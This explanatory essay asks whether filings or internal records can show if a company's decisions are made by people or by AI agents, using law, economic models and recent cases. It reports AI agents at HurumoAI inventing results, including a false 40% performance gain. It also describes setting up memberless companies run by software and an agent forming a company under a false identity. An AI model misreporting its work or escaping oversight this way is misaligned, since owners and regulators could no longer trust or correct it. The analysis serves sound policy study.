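# Whether any filing could distinguish human-supervised from AI-directed corporate decisions

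## What corporate filings record about who decides

Companies must submit documents, called filings, to public authorities. These include a certificate when the company forms, an annual report, a tax return and, if it sells securities to the public, regular disclosures to investors. Tax offices, regulators and police use filings to learn who is behind a company and what it earns. Some companies have begun to hand business decisions to AI agents, software systems that choose and take actions toward a goal without a human directing each step. This raises the question of whether any filing could show if a person or software made a company's decisions.

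Some people worry that AI systems could build up money and influence through ordinary, lawful business. Others reply that such a system could not stay hidden for long, because taxes, reporting duties and the monitoring of bank accounts would expose it. They assume that a company run by software looks different in its filings and bank records from one run by people.

Two imaginary companies help test that assumption. Firm A and Firm B are small Delaware corporations that sell kitchen goods online. Each has a sole director, who is also its only officer and shareholder. Both use the same AI agent, which in one month gives them the same 200 recommendations about prices, stock, suppliers and advertising. Firm A's director studies each recommendation and checks the figures behind it before approving it, while Firm B's director approves all 200 without opening them. Both firms therefore buy the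 same goods, charge the same prices and earn the same profit.

### What the forms ask

A Delaware certificate of incorporation gives the company's name, its registered office and agent, its purpose ("any lawful act or activity" is enough), the shares it may issue, and the name and address of the incorporator, the person who signs the certificate. It must name the first directors only if the incorporator's role ends on filing. The certificate for a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form popular with small businesses, discloses even less. It must give the company's name and its registered office and agent, but it can omit every owner and manager. Both documents are filed before the company has made many decisions, and neither has to describe how it will make them.

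A Delaware corporation updates the names on file in its annual report, which lists its principal place of business, its directors, and the officer or director who signs. Firm A and Firm B each list one director. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so the report will always name a human as director, whether a person or an AI makes the firm's decisions.

The federal corporate tax return, Form 1120, mostly records results, such as receipts, cost of goods, wages, deductions and tax due. The two firms put the same number in every box. The return also includes an attestation, in which an officer declares under penalties of perjury that he has examined the return and believes it to be true, correct and complete. This declaration covers his review of the return, not of the decisions behind the results. The director of Firm B, who opened none of the 200 recommendations, can sign it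 honestly after examining the return. If he signs without reading the return either, his declaration is false, but the tax office receives exactly the same document.

Securities filings come closest to recording how a company reaches decisions. If the two firms sold shares to the public, most of what they filed would again concern identity and results, and their top officers would have to certify the accounts. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission also requires a public company to state how often its board met, name directors who attended fewer than 75% of their meetings, describe the board's role in overseeing risk, and explain how it sets executive pay, including the role of outside consultants. These items concern process, but each covers a narrow subject, and the company writes the answers. Both firms could report that their board reviews and approves all important recommendations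 of the AI system. Firm B's statement would be misleading, perhaps fraudulent, but a reader would need evidence from outside the filing to know it.

A company can also voluntarily disclose that an AI takes part in its decisions. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in 2025, and its chief executive has said that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites a recent filing, according to which SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. A company that preferred not to disclose an AI's role could leave it out, since the standard forms have no line for it. Delaware's 2026 draft bill is one attempt to change that, through a separate legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) for companies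 managed by an AI agent.

### What stays inside the company

More of the evidence is in internal records, which a company keeps and an authority sees only on request. These include board minutes, written resolutions, emails and the log of the director's approvals. A tax examiner can summon them, a prosecutor can subpoena them, and a Delaware shareholder can go to court for some of them. The approval logs of Firm A and Firm B may well differ, for instance in the time between clicks. But their minutes can match word for word, because a resolution records that the director approved a proposal and seldom how long she thought about it.

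Until somebody investigates, no document records what the director understood, whether he would have refused a bad proposal, or whether he knew he could. Sworn testimony or an examination of computers may reveal these facts. Each step beyond the filing costs an authority more, and it needs some reason to pick this company out of the millions that file before it takes the first one.

### Approving what others prepare

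It would be a mistake to treat the match between the two firms as a loophole that AI opened. Company law has long expected directors to approve what other people prepare. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen gave the classic description in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides a decision into four steps:

- initiation, the drawing up of proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
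- implementation, the carrying out of what has won approval;
- monitoring, the measuring and rewarding of the performance of those responsible.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that organisations whose managers do not own them survive by separating the two. Managers propose and carry out decisions, and the board approves and monitors them.

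In Firm A and Firm B, the AI agent initiates decisions and probably implements them too, by placing the orders, while the director ratifies them. A minute or an approval log records the ratification, but a filing records at most the name of the person entitled to give it. Ratification works as a check only if that person might say no. Firm B's director rubber-stamps the agent's decisions, so his ratification is not a check. In economists' terms, he keeps formal authority, the legal right to decide, but lets real authority, the effective control, pass to the software.

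The check is useful with present systems. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, almost entirely with AI agents and served as its chief executive alongside one of them. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made up", and that he had to keep verifying whether their work existed. One agent reported a 40% gain in mobile performance when nobody had done any development. A director like Firm B's would have approved plans built on that figure.

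Delaware law nonetheless gives directors wide latitude to rely on others. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on any other "person", such as an outside adviser, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care. It seems unsettled whether the section covers an AI agent's recommendations. An AI agent is not an officer or an employee, and on the ordinary reading it is not a "person" either. A director might argue that she relied on the employee who operates the system or the firm that supplies it, or that its output had become part of the company's records.

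Scholars have used the business judgment rule to examine how much a director must add to the advice. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and do not second-guess decisions merely because they turned out badly. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, stress the duty to be informed. They argue that AI can supply information that human experts could not, so a board that ignores it may one day no longer count as reasonably informed, and would then lose the rule's protection. They point to *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware case in which the court found that directors had breached their duty because they prepared poorly for a decision, not because of the decision's substance.

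Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that courts defer to directors under the business judgment rule because the decisions are the directors' own. They accept that directors never had to perform every task behind a decision themselves, but think this reason for deference weakens when an opaque system in effect settles the outcome. They consider deference defensible only where AI mediates human judgment and does not replace it. If AI replaced that judgment, the rule would in their view protect "abdication".

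On this view, Firm A's director keeps her protection and Firm B's director should lose his. Helleringer and Möslein may not disagree. They are concerned about directors who consult AI too little, but they also cite studies in which people combined AI advice badly with their own reasoning and tended to adopt it in full, especially on heavily quantitative questions. A director may therefore face pressure both to consult the AI and to show that she did not simply follow it.

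Human supervision is difficult to show. Montagnani and Passador warn that the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation and human oversight, could lead companies to produce records of supervision in place of exercising judgment. If they are right, requiring more documents would not by itself distinguish the two firms, because Firm B could produce them too.

### Companies with no human in control

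The legal literature came to this subject through a more extreme case, the company with no human in charge even on paper. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restates a technique that Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, began to publish in 2014. It has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC, files the paperwork and becomes its only member, as the owners of an LLC are called.
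2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the LLC does whatever a specified software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The software does not need to be intelligent in any strong sense; an automated broker of cloud computing would be enough. Only the first step requires a formation filing, and at that point the company looks like any other new LLC. Delaware, for example, does not require companies to file the operating agreement, which is the document that transfers control to the software.

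The lawyer Matt Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern offers two workarounds. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both, so each still has a member. Or the operating agreement can leave the members in place but make any change so difficult that they could never in practice interfere with the software. Bayern adds that one permissive state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed.

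Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, found the technique alarming. LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that a legal entity gives an algorithm an identity under which it can trade, accumulate wealth and conceal what it is. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the entities they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have non-human controllers. LoPucki expects such entities to prosper first in crime, where having no body to arrest is an advantage, and the article focuses less on lawful business. But the claim about detection also applies to lawful companies.

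Bayern describes this reaction as "honest horror", leaves the benefits and dangers of autonomous entities for another time, and spends the essay answering Scherer. The two show little sign of disagreeing about detection. Bayern remarks that people could get a similar result by defying the law, which would be extremely difficult to detect or prevent.

LoPucki's complaint is about missing names, which a legislature can require companies to disclose. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many American companies to report the individuals who own or substantially control them, although in March 2025 the Treasury dropped the requirement for companies formed in the United States. Even a complete register would not pick out Firm B, because it would correctly list the man who is legally its owner and director.

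People have stayed involved in the 2026 attempts to let AI run real businesses. In April, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop with $100,000. After about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, its AI had cost about as much, and a little over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna chose to dismiss an employee for lateness after a staff member asked it what Andon's co-founder conceded was "a leading question", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which cited TIME. People at Andon Labs, the worker's legal employer, then reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026). Another start-up, Skyfall, announced in July that it would buy a small company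 and give an AI control of pricing, marketing, finance and operations. Under the plan described in PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), humans would keep only the legal and regulatory duties: signing the acquisition documents, setting up the banking and filing the taxes.

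## Why approving and deciding leave the same record

A signature shows that somebody with the right to approve a decision did so, but it reveals little about who shaped the decision. Economists and political scientists have long studied this problem, mostly in organisations where humans did both the shaping and the approving. Their work explains why Firm A and Firm B could look alike even to an investigator who sees more than the filings. It also raises a doubt about Firm A, because a director who reads everything may still have less influence over decisions than she thinks.

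### When it pays not to look

The standard model comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). A principal has formal authority to choose a project. An agent, which in economics means anyone who acts for another, investigates the possible projects and proposes one. Here the principal is the director and the agent is the AI system.

At first, neither the principal nor the agent knows what any project would yield. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Both can investigate. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does the same with probability e. The principal can raise E, but this takes time and effort, written g(E), and each further increase takes more than the last.

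If the principal is informed, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth B to her, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent's choice serves her. Since αB is better than nothing, and she might do worse by choosing for herself, she accepts. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore:

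EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The agent has real authority when it is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

To see how much she should investigate, consider a small increase in E. It gives her B more often, but in those cases she would already have received αeB on average by accepting what the agent proposed. The gain is only the difference, and she should stop investigating when the extra cost, g′(E), has risen to meet it:

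g′(E) = B(1 − αe)

The better informed and better aligned the adviser, the smaller the right-hand side and the less she reviews.

The effect can be strong, for example when B = 1 and the cost of investigating is E²/2, so that g′(E) = E. In the full model e also changes, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts in less work. Software does not obviously do this, so e can stay fixed here. With a mediocre adviser, α = e = 0.5, the director chooses E = 0.75, and the agent has real authority with probability 0.125. With an excellent one, α = e = 0.95, she chooses E of about 0.10, and that probability rises to about 0.86.

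In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both sides prefer the same project. Out of 200 recommendations, the director with the mediocre adviser would be informed about 150 and overrule 75, while the director with the excellent adviser would be informed about 20 and overrule one. Both give the same signature for whatever their companies go on to do, and no form requires them to report E.

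Neither of these directors is negligent, because each reviews exactly as much as is worthwhile. Firm B's director may be lazy, but he may also have worked out that reading 200 sound recommendations would take more effort than it is worth.

In the version above, both sides investigate at once, whereas the directors of Firm A and Firm B see a recommendation first and then decide whether to check it. Aghion and Tirole also cover this case. Once a proposal has arrived, how often the agent comes up with one no longer matters, so e drops out and the condition becomes g′(E) = B(1 − α). With the same numbers, the director investigates half of the mediocre adviser's proposals and 5% of the excellent one's. Her review now depends only on alignment, which she has to judge largely from past results, so a system that has seemed reliable gets the same light review whether or not it is well aligned.

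Review can also be thin for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, such as overload and urgency. If the director has ten mediocre advisers instead of one, and the burden of review depends on her total effort across all of them, she investigates each with probability 0.075, compared with 0.10 for a single excellent adviser. In the model, the sooner an opportunity expires, the shorter the check, and if α is high enough the principal does not check at all. Prices in an online shop, for example, may need to change within hours, which leaves little time for study.

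Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance. A superior may knowingly approve a proposal she would not have chosen, to save her interventions for important matters. An "approved" entry in a log can therefore mean that the director agreed after study, that she disagreed but let it pass, or that she never looked.

An uninformed director still has a little power. If some projects would lose money, she can refuse to sign until the agent proves that its proposal would not. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify without effort or expense, and not with soft information, which she has to take on trust. The invented progress reports at HurumoAI must have looked like hard information until Ratliff checked them.

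### What a record without refusals proves

An investigator who obtains the approval logs will probably look for overrides, the cases in which the director rejected or changed a recommendation. Neither Firm A nor Firm B has any. How strongly this suggests that neither director was paying attention depends on how good the AI is.

Let f be the share of recommendations that are flawed, and d the chance that an attentive reviewer spots a flaw and overrides the recommendation. The reviewer then overrides each recommendation with probability fd. If flaws occur independently, the chance that the reviewer overrides nothing in n decisions is (1 − fd)^n. For a director who approves everything without reading it, that chance is 1.

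The table below uses d = 0.6 and n = 200. The last column assumes the investigator initially thought it equally likely that the director read everything or nothing.

| Share of flawed recommendations | Expected flaws in 200 | Chance that an attentive reviewer overrides nothing | Probability that the director read nothing, given no overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 4 | 9% | 92% |
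| 1% | 2 | 30% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 89% | 53% |

A record without overrides becomes less informative as the AI improves. If 2% of recommendations are flawed, a month without overrides is good evidence of inattention. If only 0.1% are flawed, it is almost no evidence, raising the investigator's estimate of the probability of inattention from 50% to 53%. She would need about 4,000 decisions without an override, or 20 months' worth, to learn as much as she would from one month at the 2% flaw rate, and the company may well have changed its software by then.

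In practice the investigator is worse off than this, because she does not know the flaw rate f. The log depends only on the product of f and the detection rate d. A nearly useless reviewer who catches 3% of the flaws in a system with a 2% flaw rate will produce clean months exactly as often as a quite good one who catches 60% of the flaws in a system with a 0.1% rate. To tell them apart, somebody has to establish the flaw rate independently, for instance by planting errors.

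The table could understate or overstate the chance of a month without overrides. Flaws may come in clusters, as when one wrong shipping cost spoils fifty prices. The 200 recommendations then amount to far fewer independent tests, and a month without overrides is more likely even under careful review. But people also refuse sound recommendations out of taste, caution or error, which makes such a month less likely. A director who refuses 1% of the sound recommendations as well as the flawed ones he catches would get through 200 without an override only about 12% of the time, even if the flaw rate were 0.1%. A fussy reviewer is therefore more likely to leave evidence of review than a merely accurate one, but that evidence is easy to fake. Firm B's director could refuse two recommendations a month at random, still without reading them, and his log would look better than Firm A's.

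### Objections that nobody has to raise

A record may also contain no overrides because the subordinate never proposes anything the superior would refuse. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting overrulings must correct for this "self-censorship".

The best-known study of the problem concerns the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition. Around 1980, many observers believed that regulatory agencies ran themselves, because Congress rarely held oversight hearings, paid little attention to budgets and appointments, and often knew little about what the agencies did. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) replied that the same evidence fits an agency under firm control. Congress can reward an agency through its budget, influence who runs it, and punish it with hearings and investigations.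 An agency that understands this will serve Congress's interests without waiting for a hearing, so the more effective the threat of punishment is, the less often Congress has to carry it out.

Full control and no control can therefore produce the same visible evidence, so counting hearings more carefully would not help. Weingast and Moran tested whether the FTC's behaviour followed its overseers' preferences. They measured those preferences with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gave each senator. These ratings predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC's caseload moved with the ratings of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. When the subcommittee favoured consumer activism, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act and a smaller share under older laws, such as the one protecting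 small businesses.

After the 1976 election almost the whole subcommittee changed, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. That year Congress publicly attacked the FTC as an agency out of control, and over the next two years it halted several FTC investigations. Weingast and Moran argue that the agency had been obeying the previous subcommittee all along and had too many cases under way to change course quickly. They published the longer academic version as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983).

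The political scientist Terry Moe criticized this work in 1987. According to the student notes archived as Wikisum's *Moe*, he thought its statistics were spurious and that it overlooked President Nixon, who had appointed two successive chairmen to turn the FTC from a sleepy patronage office into an activist agency. If Moe was right, the agency and the subcommittee may have moved together without one controlling the other. He also objected that the theory showed only that Congress could control an agency, not that it did. Nor did it make clear how far an agency could stray before Congress would act. His objections weaken the finding about the FTC, but they do not restore the argument that rare hearings prove independence. If anything, they show how hard it is to establish control even with years of data on both the agency and the subcommittee.

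The method could in principle apply to a company. Suppose Firm A's director decides in March to stop selling a supplier's knives because she distrusts their quality, although they earn a good margin. Her lack of overrides in April is compatible with control if the AI agent's recommendations change to reflect her decision, but not if they would have been the same under any director.

Firm B's director might pass this test too. He may have written careful instructions when he installed the system, and if the system follows them, he has some influence on all 200 recommendations without opening one. But the argument about Congress does not automatically apply to him. The FTC heard regularly from congressional staff, and Congress could cut its budget. An AI agent adapts to a director's likely objections only if its design, its instructions or his past refusals lead it to. Firm B's director has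 never refused anything, so a system that learned from his approvals would learn that he approves everything.

### How a careful reader can still be steered

Even if Firm A's director studies every proposal, understands it fully and refuses anything that would leave her worse off, she can still end up far from the outcome she would have chosen.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The official, or agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible. The voters know exactly what they are voting on, but only the official can make a proposal, so they cannot hold out for the budget they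 would like best.

The same thing can happen with Firm A's advertising. Suppose the director would ideally spend $40,000 a month and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The AI agent's target is sales, so it proposes the largest budget that she will approve. If she refuses, the existing contract continues at $10,000 a month, which is $30,000 below her ideal. She will therefore accept up to $70,000, which is $30,000 above it, and the agent proposes that amount. (She is indifferent between $70,000 and refusing, but she would prefer $69,000 to refusing.) She checks the figures, compares the proposal with the existing contract, correctly concludes that refusing would not help her, and approves a budget $30,000 a month higher than she wanted.

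The result depends heavily on the fallback. If refusal meant no advertising, the agent could get $80,000. If refusal left an existing $30,000 contract in place, the agent could get only $50,000, and if that contract were already worth $40,000, the agent could gain nothing. Romer and Rosenthal proved that when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that the setter can pass and often raises it. They thought this could be tested in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on a figure from 1916 and was often zero. Other things being equal, the districts with the lowest fallbacks should have spent the most.

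A director, unlike a voter, can change a proposal, for example by crossing out $70,000 and writing $40,000. Wherever she does this, the effect disappears entirely, because the model requires a monopoly over proposals. Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (1990), that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

But writing an alternative takes work. To replace the advertising plan, the director would need to know which campaigns to cut and how that would affect sales. Suppose she dislikes this work as much as being $15,000 away from her ideal budget. The agent can then get $55,000, but no longer $70,000. She could ask it for several options, although the same system would write them all. She could also buy a second opinion from a different system, which would create some competition. Romer and Rosenthal asked whether competition among setters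 would eliminate their power or leave some of it intact, but did not answer the question.

A board with several members may be easier to steer than a sole director. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to whatever policy the last vote left in place. She gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead and understand what she is doing. The result holds if preferences meet a condition that is satisfied when there are many possible policies, for example when the voters are dividing up money. The setter can assemble a different majority for each step. A sole director can prevent this by refusing every proposal and keeping what she started with. No single member of a three-person board that votes by majority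 has that protection, because the other two can agree to something that leaves her worse off.

A director can therefore read every proposal without directing the firm. In Fama and Jensen's terms, a director who only ratifies decisions leaves initiation to the software, which then determines what she gets to consider. This complicates Montagnani and Passador's account of why courts defer to directors. Firm A's director gave the advertising budget her full and informed attention, but it would be odd to say she came up with the $70,000 figure.

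### Whether an unused veto is control

Human control may not require a person to make each decision. A shop owner who lets a manager order the stock still controls the shop, because she could stop him tomorrow. On a common understanding, control is a power that its holder need not exercise. Firm B's director has such a power, since he can refuse the next recommendation, change the system's instructions or switch it off. On this view, humans control both firms, and it does not matter much that filings fail to distinguish them.

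Control does not require constant intervention, as the objection says, and the argument about Congress depends on the same point. But an unused power affects what happens only if its holder would notice a reason to use it and then be willing to use it.

Firm B's director does not open the recommendations, so he would notice a bad one only if its results were bad enough. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation". The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop the project later, at a cost. She does so only if she discovers that letting it continue would lose more than stopping it would cost. If getting out of a supplier contract costs $20,000, the director has no reason to end one that is losing him $15,000. He can stop large losses if he learns of them in time, but he has very little control over smaller ones.

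A director may depend on software to learn of the decisions he could refuse. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, suggests that owners could delegate even the "big-picture monitoring" of a business to machines. In a firm that did so, the director's power to refuse would depend on the system that was supposed to alert him. If the AI agent that made the decisions also prepared the monthly summary, he could be relying on it to report its own mistakes.

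His willingness to refuse depends on the fallback, as it did with the advertising budget. In the first month, he could switch the system off and go back to running the shop himself. After three years in which only the system has dealt with suppliers and set prices, he might have to close for several weeks while he learned how the business works. He will accept more from the system when his fallback is worse, so his veto weakens each year he does not use it. His formal authority does not change, and every annual report lists him as the sole director.

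The objection is therefore partly right. A standing power to refuse gives its holder control over the outcomes she would discover in time and would rather stop than accept. For the owner who lets a manager order the stock, that may be nearly everything she cares about. Firm A's director controls more outcomes this way than Firm B's director does, but fewer than her diligence suggests. Firm B's director has no such control over decisions whose effects are too small to show in the bank balance, which could be most of the 200.

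## Where a line around "AI-controlled firm" could be drawn

Whether Firm B is an AI-controlled firm, one whose decisions an AI system effectively makes, depends on what counts as control. A disclosure law would have to settle this in words that a company could apply to itself. Legislators have at least six criteria to choose from, and four businesses help to test them:

- A trading firm. Its owner, an engineer, wrote fixed rules for buying and selling gold, and a program follows them thousands of times a day. He has no employees and rarely looks at the trades.
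- A hardware shop. Its owner inherited it and leaves everything to a human manager, who uses no AI.
- A florist. She is a sole trader without employees, who asks a chatbot what to stock and what to charge, reads the answers and follows nearly all of them. She could incorporate tomorrow and carry on in the same way.
- Firm B, whose director approves everything unread.

As most people understand "AI-controlled firm", a good definition would include Firm B and exclude the other three, though the florist is debatable. It should also exclude Firm A, whose director studies what she approves. Neither Firm A nor Firm B has employees in this test.

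### Six criteria

The easiest criterion to check is whether a firm has no human staff, because employers already report their payrolls to the tax office. Argentina's companies bill uses a version of this criterion. It would cover Firm B, but also Firm A, the trading firm and the florist, none of which employs anybody. Firm B could avoid being covered by hiring one person to pack boxes.

A law could instead define an AI-controlled firm as one where no human approves decisions before they take effect. This test would misclassify two of the cases. The law would cover the trading firm because nobody approves its orders, even though its owner wrote every rule behind them. Firm B would not be covered, since its director approves all 200 recommendations.

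Based on Fama and Jensen's distinction between initiating and ratifying a decision, the line could be whether an AI originates most of the proposals. It does in Firm B, but also in Firm A and at the florist's. Who originated a proposal can also depend on how someone phrases a question. If the florist asks whether to stop selling tulips and the chatbot agrees, the idea was arguably hers, but if she asks what to stop selling and it answers "tulips", the idea was the chatbot's.

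Drawing the line at the absence of routine human supervision comes closer to what people mean by "AI-controlled firm". The florist reads the advice and the hardware shop's manager oversees the work, so neither business qualifies. Of Firms A and B, only B qualifies. The trading firm still qualifies because nobody checks its trades. The drawback is that the classification now depends on what a director does between receiving a recommendation and approving it, which no filing records.

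A stricter law might cover only companies in which no human can in practice refuse the AI's decisions. It would cover the memberless LLC in Bayern's technique. Firm B would not be covered at first but might be after some years, as its director lost the ability to run the shop himself, though nothing would show when that happened.

The strictest criterion is that no human sets the goals. Firm B does not meet it, because its director told his system to sell kitchen goods at a profit, and almost no company founded by a person would meet it either. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, imagines a harder case in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). Somebody tells an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the shoes' appeal by selling them, and forms a company under a false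 identity to do so. The person set the agent a design goal, but no human set the goal of running a shoe business.

| Criterion | Trading firm | Hardware shop | Florist | Firm B | Separates Firm B from Firm A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human staff | Wrongly caught | Left out | Wrongly caught | Caught | No |
| No human signature | Wrongly caught | Left out | Left out | Missed | No |
| AI originates most proposals | Wrongly caught, if its program counts as AI | Left out | Wrongly caught | Caught | No |
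| No routine human supervision | Wrongly caught | Left out | Left out | Caught | Yes |
| No human able in practice to refuse | Left out | Left out | Left out | Missed at first | Perhaps after some years |
| No human sets the goals | Left out | Left out | Left out | Missed | No |

No single criterion gets every case right, but a combination can. Suppose the law covered companies where most proposals come from an AI that no human routinely supervises, and did not count a program that follows fixed rules as AI. It would cover Firm B but not Firm A, the florist, the hardware shop or the trading firm. So the claim that nobody could define an AI-controlled firm is too strong.

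The exception for fixed rules has some support in Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025). Knobel argues there that a person who programs a contract to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls the business, much as the founder of a trust controls the trust through instructions. He contrasts this with systems that act with "substantial autonomy", in ways their developers cannot always predict, explain or control. But if the engineer replaced his rules with a model that retrained itself every night on the day's prices, he would have chosen the method and could no longer predict the trades. The law would then have to define how unpredictable a program must be to count as AI.

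### How to count decisions

"Most proposals" and "routinely" both require somebody to count. Imagine a third director, who uses the same software as the other two. In one month it sends him 150 price changes, 30 stock orders, 15 recommendations about suppliers and 5 about advertising. He studies everything about suppliers and advertising and approves the rest unread. The prices and stock orders put $40,000 at stake, and the suppliers and advertising $160,000. The share of decisions that he leaves to the AI depends on the method of counting:

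| Method of counting | Approved unread | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every recommendation separately | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| All price changes as one monthly list | 31 of 51 | 61% |
| Price changes as one list, stock orders as another | 2 of 22 | 9% |
| By money at stake | $40,000 of $200,000 | 20% |

With a threshold of one half, this company is AI-controlled by the first two methods but not by the last two. The director could choose the result by changing how the software groups its messages. Weighting decisions by money would prevent this, but it would give almost no weight to dismissing a low-paid employee, a decision many people would particularly want a human to make.

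Where the line falls also depends on the kind of decision. Fagan points out that owners need managers less when they can compute the right decision in advance. A machine can follow an instruction to buy materials at the lowest price by a certain date, but a human manager might also hear that the supplier's quality is slipping or that its workers are about to strike. Pricing may therefore pass to software long before the choice of suppliers does. Fagan also expects that companies could move routines that need no manager into separate legal entities. A retailer that did this with its pricing would create a company that was AI-controlled by almost any definition. The retailer could then merge the two again, and the combined company would not be AI-controlled.

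Decisions about mergers, industrial policy or the composition of the board are at the other end. Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, argue that an algorithm should never be the only decision-maker here, because strategy involves too much that nobody can specify beforehand. They do not think adding a human to check the output at the end is enough, because that person may be overloaded and took no part in the process that produced it. They prefer a process in which people and software work on the decision together. This may well produce better decisions, but it would make the companies harder to classify. If a director and an AI agent exchange drafts of a merger plan for three weeks, it is not obvious that either of them originated it.

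### Scales of automation

One response is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. The classic ten-level scale comes from a 1978 report by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 3, the computer suggests an action that the human need not follow. At level 5, it carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at level 8, it does the whole job and tells the human about it only if asked. At level 10, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

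The florist is at about level 3 and the trading firm at about level 8. Firm A and Firm B are both at level 5 because the scale describes how people and machines divide a task, and the two firms divide it in the same way. The scale does not measure how much thought goes into the approval. It also ranks the trading firm as more automated than Firm B. That is true of the orders, but it does little to settle who controls the business.

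A more recent scale does include supervision. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates from 0 to 5 how far present systems automate each one. (O*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs.) At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At level 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

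Firm A is fairly clearly at level 4. Firm B is at level 4 if the test is approval and level 5 if it is supervision, so a rater would rate the two firms differently only if they knew that Firm B's director approves without reading. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also split a task when AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and dividing the work differently could have changed the totals.

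Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied this scale to its own AI research and development. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at level 5.

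The 26% is easy to misread because the headline of Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* replaces "leads" with "drives", while level 4 by definition includes a human who supervises and approves. It is harder to know how closely the humans supervised. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings, and according to Mint it drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Such records would usually show that an employee approved something but seldom whether she had read it, so work she approved unread could count as level 4 rather than level 5. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, and its models were rating their own share of the work. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

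The company also published numbers that make its research look far more automated. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents during August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to humans. The employees who direct the agents presumably also saw many of the results, but no staff could examine a billion decisions a month. Humans are therefore involved in every part of the work when it is counted by task, but would be involved in almost none of it if it were counted by agent decision.

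The answer can also change quickly. In the index, Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and a single annual report would cover that whole period. Control could also return to a person, since Firm B's director might read everything in January, stop during a busy summer and start again after a bad quarter. If a form covered the whole year, he would have to average his own attention, and if it covered one day, he could choose to be attentive that day.

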